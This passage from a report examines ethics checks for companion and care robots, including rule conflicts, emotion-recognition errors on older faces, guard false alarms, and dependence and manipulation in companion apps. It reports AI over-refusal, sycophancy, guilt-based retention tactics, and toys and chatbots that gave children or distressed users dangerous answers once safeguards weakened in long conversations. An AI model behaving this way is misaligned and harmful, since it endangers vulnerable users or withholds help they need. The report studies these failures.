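The rule has a trigger (the person on the floor), a response with a time limit (the call) and an exception. The exception is meant to protect autonomy, since someone who has merely slipped may not want an ambulance. A robot can't detect autonomy, so the designers use assent as a stand-in and detect it with speech recognition.

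Another rule tells the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Each rule seems sensible on its own. Suppose Joan falls at 5:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off 30 seconds later.

| Time | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| 5:00:00 | Joan falls and refuses help, so the robot must not call until 5:04:00. |
| 5:00:30 | The smoke alarm sounds, so the robot must call by 5:02:30. |
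| 5:02:30 | The fire rule's deadline passes while the fall rule still forbids the call. |

No robot could obey both rules. (Calinescu and colleagues give the ban as four minutes in their list of rules and three in their discussion, but the rules conflict either way.)

Software can find such conflicts before anyone builds the robot. A toolkit called SLEEC-TK translates each rule into a formal language that represents events and the passing of time. A model checker then examines the rules in pairs and searches for a sequence of events after which the robot can't obey both. It also reports a rule as redundant if obeying another rule always means obeying it. Calinescu and colleagues suggest resolving this conflict by shortening the ban to one minute, which would let the robot call between 5:01:00 and 5:02:30.

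A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, analyses all the rules together. Its users also list what the robot must never allow and what it must remain able to do. The analysis showed that the fall rule was too restrictive, because the robot would treat an unconscious person, who can't assent, like someone who had refused. In the revised rule, the ban applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs a new ability to check responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether the person responds.

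These discoveries are useful because a committee could easily approve both original rules without imagining a fall and a fire in the same minute. But the repairs involve moral choices that the software can't make. Shortening the ban means Joan's refusal counts for one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would have removed the conflict and left the rest of her protection intact.

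Errors can also return when people turn the rules into a program. Calinescu and colleagues write that the robot, when running, blocks the call unless the person assents or something more urgent, such as a fire, overrides the ban. They probably simplified for brevity, but a programmer who followed this description literally would leave out the test for responsiveness and again stop the robot from helping someone unconscious.

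The revised rule still works badly for Joan. She might lie on the floor with a broken hip and say, "No, don't call anyone. Peter will help me up." She is responsive but does not assent, so the rule requires the robot to wait. The designers could add an exception for people who can't understand the decision, but the robot would need a way to recognise them. Torras notes that a person's state of mind is hard to evaluate and changes over time.

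### Exceptions to exceptions

The same language could express a rule for Joan's question. This one is invented:

*When Joan asks for Peter, invite her to talk about him,*
*unless she asks directly whether he is dead, then tell her gently,*
*unless she is very distressed, then call a carer.*

If more than one exception applies, the robot follows the outermost one, which here is the last. So if Joan is distressed and asks directly whether Peter is dead, the robot gets a carer instead of answering. If the designers swapped the last two lines, it would tell her the truth. The order of the lines determines whether calming Joan has priority over being honest with her.

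The word "distressed" is also a problem because the rule treats distress as either present or absent. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) rewrites SLEEC rules for a healthcare robot in fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be true to a degree. Joan might count as 0.6 distressed, which describes her state more accurately than a yes or no. Someone still has to decide which signs of distress amount to 0.6 and how the robot should respond at that level.

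Exceptions therefore only partly answer particularism, since each one covers a situation that somebody thought of. Townsend and colleagues accept that applying a principle always involves judgement, and that some moral conflicts may have no resolution. Calinescu and colleagues regard the question of when a set of rules is sufficient as open. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how to translate the rules into logic that ordinary software on a robot can process, but states that people must still review the ethics of the whole system.

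People can also disagree about how to repair a faulty rule. Dennis and Fisher report that the researchers who built the smart home that wouldn't evacuate couldn't agree on a fix at first.

Under the SLEEC method, Calinescu and colleagues want a project to stop if the people involved can't agree or if the robot can't detect what the rules require it to. They consider cancellation a good outcome in these cases, though a company that has already taken thousands of orders may disagree.

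### Whether machines should have moral decisions at all

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to the whole enterprise. Their target is the artificial moral agent, by which they mean a robot that reasons about moral questions without a person's input at the time. Their case against selling such robots has four main premises:

1. A machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. A therapy dog does this, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics.
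2. Designers can prevent harm with safety features and by limiting where people use the machine, as they do with lift doors and lawnmowers.
3. Anything beyond safety would require a standard for right answers, which we don't have. Even if machines met such a standard, relying on them could weaken our own moral skills.
4. Describing a machine as moral invites users to believe that it cares about them.

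They conclude that machine ethicists have given no good reason to build these robots, and they call for a moratorium on selling robots whose makers say they can reason ethically. Their example of a better arrangement is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and advises the operator, who makes the decision.

The first premise works well for Paro, the robot seal, which can comfort Joan without saying anything about Peter, but less well for a robot that talks. In the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the philosopher Fabio Fossa argues that if a task calls for moral judgement when a person does it, automating the task hands over that judgement as well. Answering Joan is such a task. Whether her robot speaks or stays silent, it will affect her, even if its maker didn't anticipate the question.

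Misselhorn (2019) similarly argues in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* that a care system will often have to regulate its own behaviour, even if we don't want machines to replace human carers. According to Reiter and colleagues, Formosa and Ryan also consider artificial moral agents essential if AI is to fit into social life.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that the maker should keep talking robots away from people like Joan, or have the robot pass her question to a carer, much as Corti leaves the decision to the operator. Both options are viable, and the second is often better than letting the robot answer. But both defeat much of the purpose of a companion, which is to be there when no carer is. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas, who also contributed to the reply, thinks fixed rules are enough for today's healthcare robots. He says a robot meant to make a patient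 feel cared for might be different, because it would have to weigh the goals of her treatment against her feelings.

Adam Poulsen, the reply's first author, proposes a compromise in which a robot makes moral decisions only in predetermined situations and safety always comes first. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the controls to preserve her independence, but locks her out if she is about to hit someone. He also cites his own study with 102 participants, which found a care robot that adapted to the user's values acceptable and usable. The study is evidence about what people like, but his further claim that such a robot might cause less psychological harm is still a hypothesis.

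The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Alan Winfield, who built the robot that steers people away from a hole, agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that explicit moral agents are not inevitable. He noted in 2019 that none was in real-world use, and he wanted public consultation and unusually strict oversight if that ever changed. The Andersons share the worry behind the fourth premise and consider it wrong to make vulnerable people believe that a robot has feelings for them. Reiter and colleagues reviewed ten papers on the subject and classed one as for such agents, two as against and seven as neutral.

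Some philosophers object that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that artificial agents lack the experience that lets a virtuous person perceive those reasons, even if they behave just as that person would. If this is correct, Joan's robot deserves no praise for a kind answer. But the guarantee doesn't depend on whether the robot deserves praise, because the five conditions concern only what it does.

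The argument against artificial moral agents therefore does not refute the first condition. It does show that saying "the robot decides" is misleading when a check applies written rules. People made the decision about Joan when they wrote the exceptions and ordered them, and the Andersons want a machine's designers and builders to be blamed for its unethical behaviour.

### Who chooses

Malle says a robot should learn "the norms of its community". Joan belongs to several communities, including a family that disagrees and a care home with its own policy. In *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, Arnold and Scheutz ask whether a robot works for the person in front of it, for the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or for society at large.

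In practice, the maker first decides what the robot can detect, which rules it starts with and which settings anyone else can change. Torras describes three kinds of setting that could divide up the remaining choices. With "opt in", the user selects a preference. With "opt out", the user can change a default. With "no way out", nobody can switch the limit off.

For Joan, the ban on threats should have no exceptions. The care home might set the robot to invite her to talk about Peter by default, which would keep it consistent with the staff. Early in her illness, Joan could have chosen to be told the truth, if someone had asked her. Dennis and Fisher give a simpler example, in which a home robot checks that a smoker understands the risks and then lets him smoke. Joan's robot can't settle the matter in one conversation, because she may no longer understand the question by the time the answer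 matters.

Someone other than the user often buys the robot. A daughter who pays for it and sets it up may choose the comforting answer because she gives the same one when she is asked, and her brother may learn of this only when he hears the robot say it. ElliQ's code limits this influence by requiring the user to agree before the robot promotes a caregiver's goal, but that protection weakens as the user's understanding declines.

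The state sets outer limits. Calinescu and colleagues count the EU's AI Act and its data-protection law among the binding sources for their robot's rules, but neither law specifies how to answer a widow who asks for her husband. The maker, the home and the family are left to decide, and since many people never change a default setting, Joan will probably hear whatever the maker chose.

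## How often a check misreads the user or judges wrongly

Suppose Joan's family and her care home finally agree that the robot should call a carer if she is very distressed. To apply this rule, the check has to recognise her distress (the second of the five conditions, that the facts are perceived correctly) and then decide correctly what the robot should do (the third, that the verdicts are right). Researchers have measured how often software fails at each task, though seldom in the same system and hardly ever in a companion robot.

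### What "over 90% accuracy" might mean

UBTECH claims that the U1 recognises more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy. The robot estimates them from the user's face, tone of voice and way of speaking, according to Free Press Journal's *This Newly Launched Humanoid Robot Doubles Up As A Personal Companion*. UBTECH's launch release doesn't specify the test, the data or the kind of people the robot was tested on. HK01's *全球首款全尺寸超仿生機械人售價¥17萬 主打情感陪伴模樣可定製* (2026), a report from a November trade fair in Wuzhen, still attributes the figure only to the company.

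An accuracy figure means little unless we know what counted as a correct answer. It may have been the emotion an actor was told to show, or the label most volunteers gave to a video clip of a stranger. An ethics check depends on what the user actually feels, which a test can approximate only by asking her. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed studies of facial movement and found that adults scowl on only about 30% of the occasions when they are angry, so a program that relied on scowls could recognise every one and still miss most anger.

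Accuracy also depends on the mix of emotions in the test. If a user is calm in 900 of 1,000 test moments and sad, frightened or angry in the other 100, a program that always answers "calm" would be 90% accurate without ever detecting distress. UBTech's model may be much better than this, but readers can't tell from a single overall percentage. The company would have to publish a result for each emotion, including how often the robot missed fear and how often it reported fear that wasn't there.

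Independent results for natural speech are far lower than 90%. In a contest at the 2025 speech conference Interspeech, research teams tried to recognise eight categories of emotion in podcast recordings. The best systems scored a little over 40% on a measure that weights rare and common emotions equally. That score isn't directly comparable with an accuracy figure, and the U1 can also use the face, but UBTech claims to distinguish more than twice as many categories.

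Owners' experience won't soon show how often these checks misread users or judge wrongly. UBTech's founder now expects to deliver only 1,500 to 2,000 U1 robots this year, according to The Standard's *Humanoid AI companions disappoint buyers with limited capabilities*. The first customers include two Chinese car-dealership groups and a robot park in South Korea, so many of the people who talk to these early robots will be visitors rather than lonely people at home.

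### Older faces, illness and children

The best evidence on older users concerns facial expressions. In *Faces or Models?*, Wang (2026) tested five open-source recognition models on 2,052 photographs of posed expressions from 171 adults aged 19 to 80. Every model was less accurate on older faces, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. If the U1's model had a similar gap, an accuracy of 90% on younger faces would fall to about 75% to 78% on older ones.

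Part of the loss comes from the faces, not the software. Human raters also did worse on older faces, by 8.6 points, and older adults differed more from one another when they posed anger, fear and happiness. But the models trained on AffectNet, a large photo collection, labelled older people's neutral faces as sad or angry 62% of the time. If Joan's robot did this, it might interrupt her with soothing music whenever she sat quietly, or call a carer so often that the staff stopped coming.

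*Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) found the same error, which became more common with age. The study's model also tended to confuse older people's sadness with disgust and children's fear with surprise. A robot that mistakes a child's fear for surprise may continue the game that frightened her.

The problem was already known in 2015, when *Through a glass darkly* showed that an earlier recognition program rated older people's neutral faces as less neutral than young people's. Wrinkles can resemble the folds of a frown or a smile, as *Remembering past emotions* explains, and glasses can hide the area around the eyes.

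Makers should be able to reduce these errors. When Wang retrained only the last layer of each model on older faces, the age gap shrank from 11–21 points to 4 points or less. The models had apparently extracted the right information but put it in the wrong category. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025) also describes methods that improve results on older faces, such as training a model to estimate age and expression together. A maker could therefore fix much of the problem, but a customer can't tell whether the maker has done so. Wang's results also may not apply to Joan, who at 84 is older than anyone in the photographs and whose expressions aren't posed.

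There is much less evidence on dementia. *Characteristic Facial Expressions During Visual Fixation in Japanese Older Adults* studied the faces of people looking at a cross on a screen and linked a movement around the mouth to low scores on a test of memory and thinking. The researchers had no clinical diagnoses for the participants and warn that dental problems might have influenced the result. If the link is real, a robot could mistake a sign of cognitive decline for an emotion.

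Pain is a harder case, because a person with advanced dementia may be unable to describe it and may depend on others to notice it in her face. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* compared a commercial program, FaceReader, with trained human observers. The facial movements the program reported were correct less often for older faces than for younger ones, although other measures showed no such difference. Its agreement with the observers was low to moderate at any age, and the researchers concluded that it still needed a human observer.

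A person's words can reveal some of what their face doesn't. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave language models pictures and dialogue from social scenes and found that the models' ability to recognise and explain the characters' emotions was beginning to resemble that of human participants. The pictures helped the models recognise mixed emotions but made them somewhat worse at recognising basic ones. These results are encouraging for a robot that listens as well as looks, though Joan's words may be as hard to interpret as her face.

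### Age, capacity and suicidal intent

An ethics check often depends on facts that are even harder to see than a mood. Age is the easiest of these to estimate. In a 2024 evaluation by the American standards institute NIST, the best program's estimates from visa photographs were wrong by about three years on average. That is accurate enough to tell a young child from an older adult, but not a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. The owner of a household robot can register everyone who lives there, so the robot, unlike a website, would need to estimate only visitors' ages.

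Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, capacity to consent depends on whether a person can understand, remember and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and then communicate a choice. A robot can't estimate this from a photograph. The same person may be able to decide what to wear but not whether to sell their house, and their ability may change between morning and evening. The Act also says that an unwise decision doesn't by itself show a lack of capacity. A robot could begin roughly as a nurse would, by asking the person to explain in their own words what they are agreeing to. But some people with dementia remain fluent and polite long after they have lost track of what they are discussing, so a check that relied on fluency would overestimate their understanding.

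Suicidal intent is hard to judge, even for specialists. Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors*, combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that the usual risk factors predicted later suicidal thoughts and acts only slightly better than chance. A guard model can't be expected to predict whether the widow who doesn't want to wake up tomorrow will harm herself, but at most to flag that someone needs to ask her.

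Recognising a risk can require combining two sentences that are each harmless alone. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a user told chatbots that he had just lost his job, then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. Some of the chatbots listed bridges. A check that examined only the question, or only the factually correct answer, would have had little basis for blocking the response.

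### Verdicts that change with the wording

The third condition requires the check to judge correctly when the robot has all the facts right, and to keep doing so when someone describes the same facts differently.

The best-known early attempt is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put online in October 2021. Researchers had trained it on about 1.7 million moral judgements by ordinary people, and it answered a short description of an act with a verdict such as "it's wrong". Raters agreed with about 92% of its answers. Visitors soon found that they could change a verdict by adding a cheerful phrase, for instance that the act would make everybody happy. The raters had judged its answers to sentences like those in its training data, so the 92% does not show how well it handled sentences from people trying to confuse it.

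In tests, wording still affected the verdicts of today's far more capable language models. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how several models and a sample of Americans answered the same dilemmas. The models favored inaction more strongly than the people did. Most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so they gave opposite advice when asked whether to stop something instead of whether to continue it. The people showed no such tendency.

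If the widow asks, "Should I cancel my sister's visit?", a model with this bias would answer no, which is probably good advice. But it might also answer no if she asks, "Should I let my sister come?" The same bias could affect a check that is itself a language model. A leaning towards "no" would make the check miss harmful replies when developers ask it "Is this reply harmful?" and raise false alarms when they ask "Is this reply acceptable?" Developers can easily test for this by asking both questions about the same replies and counting the contradictions.

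The tendency to agree with the user is another source of inconsistency. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) described moral conflicts between two people to language models from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they weren't in the wrong. A companion robot usually hears only one side of a family quarrel, so it may often give its owner undeserved support.

Some evidence is more favourable. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the ethics columnist of The New York Times. But the raters had no chance to see whether the model's advice would change if the question were worded differently. All of these studies used models that developers have since replaced. The newest models may well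 be more consistent, but a robot that has to reply within half a second using its own chip can't necessarily run them.

### Misses and false alarms in emotional conversation

AI companies have published error rates for conversations about suicide. Most of these rates measure the chatbot's replies rather than a separate guard model. In Anthropic's figures from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that clearly indicated a risk of suicide or self-harm, and it refused 0.075% of harmless requests on related subjects. In longer simulated conversations, it responded appropriately 86% of the time, compared with 56% for an older model, Claude Opus 4.1.

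Longer conversations are a better guide to how a check will perform in a companion robot, because signs of distress may be spread over several messages. A person may mention a bad night, then a dead husband, then a box of tablets, with a joke in between. A check that reviews one message at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

False alarms vary greatly between products. *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on 30 questions about suicide, each asked 100 times. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the highest risk group, but the chatbots didn't reliably distinguish between the middle risk levels. Gemini was the most cautious and often declined to answer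 even low-risk questions, such as requests for statistics.

Experts may not agree on what verdict a guard should reach for some replies. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated version of GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The clinicians who helped judge replies in mental-health conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If experts disagree about roughly one reply in four, the 91% score partly depends on whose opinion OpenAI used as the standard.

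### What got past the checks in AI toys

Toys with built-in chatbots are the closest thing to a field test of companion robots with vulnerable users. In November 2025, the American consumer group PIRG published results for three of them in its annual toy report: Kumma, a teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy; Grok, a soft toy rocket from Curio (unrelated to the chatbot of the same name); and Miko 3, a small robot with a screen for a face. A fourth toy wouldn't stay connected to the internet. The testers talked to the toys about subjects a child might raise and others a child shouldn't discuss with a toy.

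Kumma did worst. It told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and explained in a friendly tone how to light a match. When a tester brought up sex, the bear went into detail and raised sexual topics the tester hadn't mentioned. The other two toys were more cautious, but not consistently.

PIRG's testers also found that toys which had deflected a subject in a short exchange could become less careful in conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour, a normal length of time to play with a favourite toy. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran in Kumma, had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safety training could become less reliable in long conversations. This is probably because each reply depends on all the text before it. After an hour, the developer's instructions are a small part of that text, and most of it is a friendly conversation in which the model has been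 going along with the user.

FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and announced a safety audit, and OpenAI cut off the company's access to its models. About a week later, FoloToy put the bear back on sale with what it described as stronger safeguards. A week is enough time to change the model, add a filter and repeat the conversations that had gone wrong, but hardly enough to find out how the toy behaves in thousands of new ones. Jing Daily's *AI toys are teaching Chinese Gen Alpha friendship* treats Kumma as an example of a "compliance gap" in the safety of AI toys.

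NBC News tested five AI toys in December 2025, and one, Miiloo, gave instructions for lighting a match and sharpening a knife. In January 2026, the children's media group Common Sense Media reported that 27% of the replies in its tests of AI toys were unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm and drugs.

The testers chose questions to provoke failures, so their results show what can get through but not how often it does in ordinary play. They don't mean that a quarter of what such a toy tells a child is unsuitable. The testers also concentrated on unsuitable answers that the checks missed. A bear that answered every question with "Ask a grown-up" would have passed most of these tests, even though a child would have stopped playing with it.

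### Ten thousand false alarms a day

To estimate what happens in ordinary use, we also need to know how rare harmful replies are. In an invented example, a company's robots draft one million replies a day, of which 1 in 10,000 would be harmful. The check misses 5% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted in a day | 100 | 999,900 |
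| Blocked by the check | 95 | 9,999 |
| Delivered to the user | 5 | 989,901 |

The check blocks 10,094 replies a day, but only 95 of them, fewer than 1%, are harmful. This is despite it catching 95% of harmful replies and passing 99% of harmless ones. There are almost 10,000 harmless replies for every harmful one, so the 1% of harmless replies it blocks far outnumber the harmful replies it catches.

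If each user hears about 100 replies a day, the million replies are one day's worth for 10,000 people. The check would reduce how often each person hears a harmful reply from about once every 100 days to about once every five and a half years, but it would also block a good reply to each person about once a day.

False alarms also affect some users more than others, which an average rate doesn't show. A guard that checks for signs of self-harm is much more likely to interrupt someone talking about a funeral, a painful illness or a dead husband than someone talking about football. A widow might have several replies blocked in an evening, while someone who rarely discusses such subjects might have none blocked in a month.

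A slower second check on flagged replies, like the one in *PGuard*, would reduce false alarms. Suppose it clears 95% of the false alarms but also mistakenly clears 5% of the flagged harmful replies. The number of harmless replies blocked each day would fall from about 10,000 to 500, but the number of harmful replies that reach users would rise from 5 to almost 10. This trade-off is probably acceptable if the harmful replies are rude jokes, but probably not if they are advice about taking tablets.

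### When the robot refuses to answer

When an ethics check wrongly blocks a companion robot's reply, the robot's silence can hurt the user, though a similar mistake in a search engine may be harmless.

Suppose the widow says, "Some nights I miss him so much that I can't see the point of it all." The language model drafts a kind answer that asks about her husband and whether she ever thinks of ending her life. The guard reacts to the words "ending her life", and the robot instead says, "I can't talk about that. Here is a number you can call." She has confided something painful, and the robot has in effect told her that she shouldn't have. She may not call the number, and may not raise the subject again with the robot or anyone else.

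The draft was also better practice than the fixed reply. A 2014 review by Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about them. A guard that blocks any mention of suicide would therefore block the question a careful clinician would ask.

A refusal could bewilder Joan. She may not understand that a filter has stopped the robot, and may conclude that it is angry with her or that something has happened to Peter. A frightened child could react similarly. False alarms also harm people indirectly by wearing out those who respond to them. If 99 out of every 100 calls to the care home's staff are mistaken, the carers will learn to finish what they are doing first, and will eventually be late to a real emergency.

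A better fallback reduces this harm. The robot could ask an open question or stay with the subject while a person joins the conversation. Makers should test the replacement replies as carefully as the check itself, because users would hear about 10,000 of them a day, based on the figures above.

### Whether an imperfect check is better than none

Defenders of ethics checks can accept all of this and still want one. Human carers also misread faces, as Wang's raters did, and they lose patience and give bad advice. People keep smoke alarms even though cooking sometimes sets them off. In the invented example, the check prevents 95 harmful replies a day, some of which might have contributed to a death.

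This argument is reasonable, but whether it succeeds depends on how bad each kind of error is. The check blocks about 105 harmless replies for every harmful one it stops, so it does more good than harm if one harmful reply is worse than 105 needless refusals. Most people would accept that ratio for replies that encourage suicide, but few would accept it for replies that are merely tactless.

Users experience the whole robot, so the check's accuracy alone can't settle the question. A useful experiment would compare the same robot with and without the check. In the version without it, the check could still run in the background and record what it would have blocked. Clinicians and people who know the users would rate the conversations without knowing which version produced them. They would count harmful replies, needless refusals and times when the robot should have asked a question or fetched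 someone but did not.

Ethics committees are unlikely to approve a trial that leaves out the check with suicidal participants. Researchers could start with actors or written conversations, then remove only the less critical parts of the check in a trial with real users. They should also include conversations at least as long as those in which the toys began to fail.

A maker would need to report results separately for each group of users. An average miss rate of 5% could mean 3% for nine users out of ten and 23% for the tenth, who might be the one with dementia. If the maker reported only the average, it could truthfully advertise a 95% success rate even though the check missed far more often for the person it was most meant to protect.

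Instead of relying on an imperfect check, the maker could spend the same money on a better language model, have the robot call a person sooner, or limit what it talks about. For some residents, the fairest comparison might be with Paro, a robotic seal that doesn't speak and so can't tell a resident where to find matches.

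## Harm that builds up although every single act was permitted

Suppose the widow's robot has a check with none of the faults described so far. It interprets her words correctly, judges each sentence correctly and reviews everything. Every evening for ninety days, she and the robot spend about forty minutes chatting about her garden, old films and the neighbours' dog. The robot is patient and never criticises her sister. The widow rings her sister four times in the first week, but by the thirteenth week she has stopped ringing her.

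Nobody reading the transcripts could find an evening when the robot did something wrong. But the widow has lost touch with her sister. If the robot's company is the reason, a series of permitted acts has caused harm, and the fifth condition has failed.

### What the check would have to remember

A check that evaluates one act at a time has to give the same verdict whenever the act and the situation are the same. Suppose the robot says, "Lovely, tell me about your day," every evening. This is harmless on the first evening, but by the ninetieth it helps keep the user from phoning other people. The check either permits the sentence both times and misses the later harm, or blocks it both times and raises a false alarm on the first evening. A more accurate guard model doesn't solve this, because it receives the same information on both evenings.

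To detect this kind of harm, the check must store something about the past. A weekly count of the user's calls would be enough, without a record of every word. Suppose the counts over thirteen weeks are 4, 4, 3, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. A check that looked only for a drop of two calls from one week to the next would miss the decline. But the first four weeks add up to 15 calls and the last four to 2, so a check that kept the early counts could easily detect it. The best comparison would be with the months before the robot arrived, but the robot has no counts from then.

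The robot can count calls only if it has access to the widow's phone or she mentions them. It also can't tell from the count why the calls stopped. Her sister may be travelling, the two may have quarrelled, or the widow may be losing her hearing and find the phone tiring. The robot can ask her, but it can't observe how she would have spent those evenings without it. Researchers get closer to an answer by comparing groups of people.

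A designer who foresees the problem can write part of the history into the rules. If the robot tracks the days since her last call, an ordinary check can apply a rule such as "after seven days, suggest another call". This works for anything the designer thought to track, but the robot wouldn't detect that she had also given up her choir.

### Dependence on a companion that is always free

The main studies of dependence concern software, not robots. A robot that shares someone's home and can touch them might create a stronger or different attachment than a chatbot does, but these studies don't test that.

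*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

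Participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. The study also had no group without a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's accompanying paper, lists the preregistered questions, which compare the voices and the topics. The results on those questions were mixed. People who spoke with the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but the advantage faded with longer daily use. The average participant used it for just over five minutes a day, far less than the widow's forty.

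Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, report another result from this trial that more closely resembles the widow's case. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned to impersonal topics, neither preference changed much. Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the finding about heavy users. But participants only stated a preference, and the researchers did not track how often they phoned people.

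Researchers can also test whether AI displaces human contact by taking the AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Half gave them up for two weeks and the rest for one day. The two-week group met more people in person, and their loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more, a small effect. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had gone back to asking friends or colleagues for help. If an assistant that drafts emails can displace a little human contact, a robot built for company might displace more, though its users may have less contact to lose.

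In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and reported lower well-being. But the researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. People with nobody to see may have kept using the app for that reason.

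*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a more reassuring result. For three weeks, people either chatted with the companion app Replika or played games, and on average the app made no significant difference to their social health or relationships. But three or four weeks may be too short to reveal this kind of harm. The widow in the invented example still rang her sister four times in the fourth week, so a trial that ended then would have found nothing wrong.

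Depending on a companion also isn't harmful in itself, since people depend on friends too. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They labelled signs of strong emotional reliance, such as letting the AI decide whether a feeling was justified, separately from signs of harm that arose from the relationship. At least one sign of reliance appeared in 63% of the conversations, but signs of harm appeared in only 10.5%. If a widow has no sister to ring, her time with the robot may replace only time spent watching television.

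### The maker's interest in a longer evening

Some companion apps make it harder to end a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in six apps, exchange four messages and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional appeals, such as guilt or the promise of a secret, to keep the user there. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, did so in none of its replies.

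The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 American adults said goodbye to a chatbot. They stayed for another 16 seconds on average if it simply wished them well, and 98 seconds if it said it wanted to tell them one more thing. Curiosity kept them there, while pushier replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time in either case.

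An ordinary ethics check could catch the crudest attempts to keep a user from leaving, such as a chatbot's claim that it exists only for her and needs her to stay. "One more thing before you go" is harder to catch, because friends say it all the time and it becomes manipulative when the robot says it every night.

The check also doesn't cover the business decisions that make such replies profitable. Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases, which tend to grow with use. A robot's maker decides whether to train the model to prolong conversations, how often the robot speaks first, which features cost extra and what happens when a payment fails. Ryan Calo, a law professor writing in Mint, imagines a robot pet that excitedly tells its owner about virtual food that she can buy for it, and that she soon has to buy. Each announcement could be true and polite,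 so there would be no reason for a check on the robot's sentences to block it.

Makers' incentives differ. The company behind the Familiar, a furry home robot about the size of a dog, told Calo that it has no advertising and gains nothing from longer use. Manipulation can also hurt a company. In their final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others. But the risk of losing customers may not protect someone who has become too attached to leave, and a company under financial pressure can change its business model after people have the robot at home.

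### Affection that the robot doesn't have

Over ninety evenings, the widow may come to believe that the robot is fond of her. The robot's greeting, "It's good to see you", is ordinary politeness, and no single use of it creates this belief. The robot's smile, its memory of her stories and its hand on her arm also contribute, mostly without stating anything false.

Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) argues that comfort of this kind isn't a real benefit. People want others to care about them, not just to believe that someone does, and a robot doesn't care about anyone. An older person who gains much from its apparent affection is therefore mistaken about what it is, and a designer who sets out to cause this mistake wrongs her, even if it makes her happier.

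Amanda and Noel Sharkey took a less absolute view. In *Granny and the Robots* (2012), they listed deception among the risks of robot care, along with the loss of human contact and privacy, but accepted that the benefits might sometimes outweigh them. In *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), they argued that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intends it to. They judged deception by whether the false impression does harm, for instance when the user overestimates how well the robot understands her and trusts it with decisions. This test fits cumulative harm better because it applies to the belief the widow ends up with, so nobody has to find the sentence that caused it.

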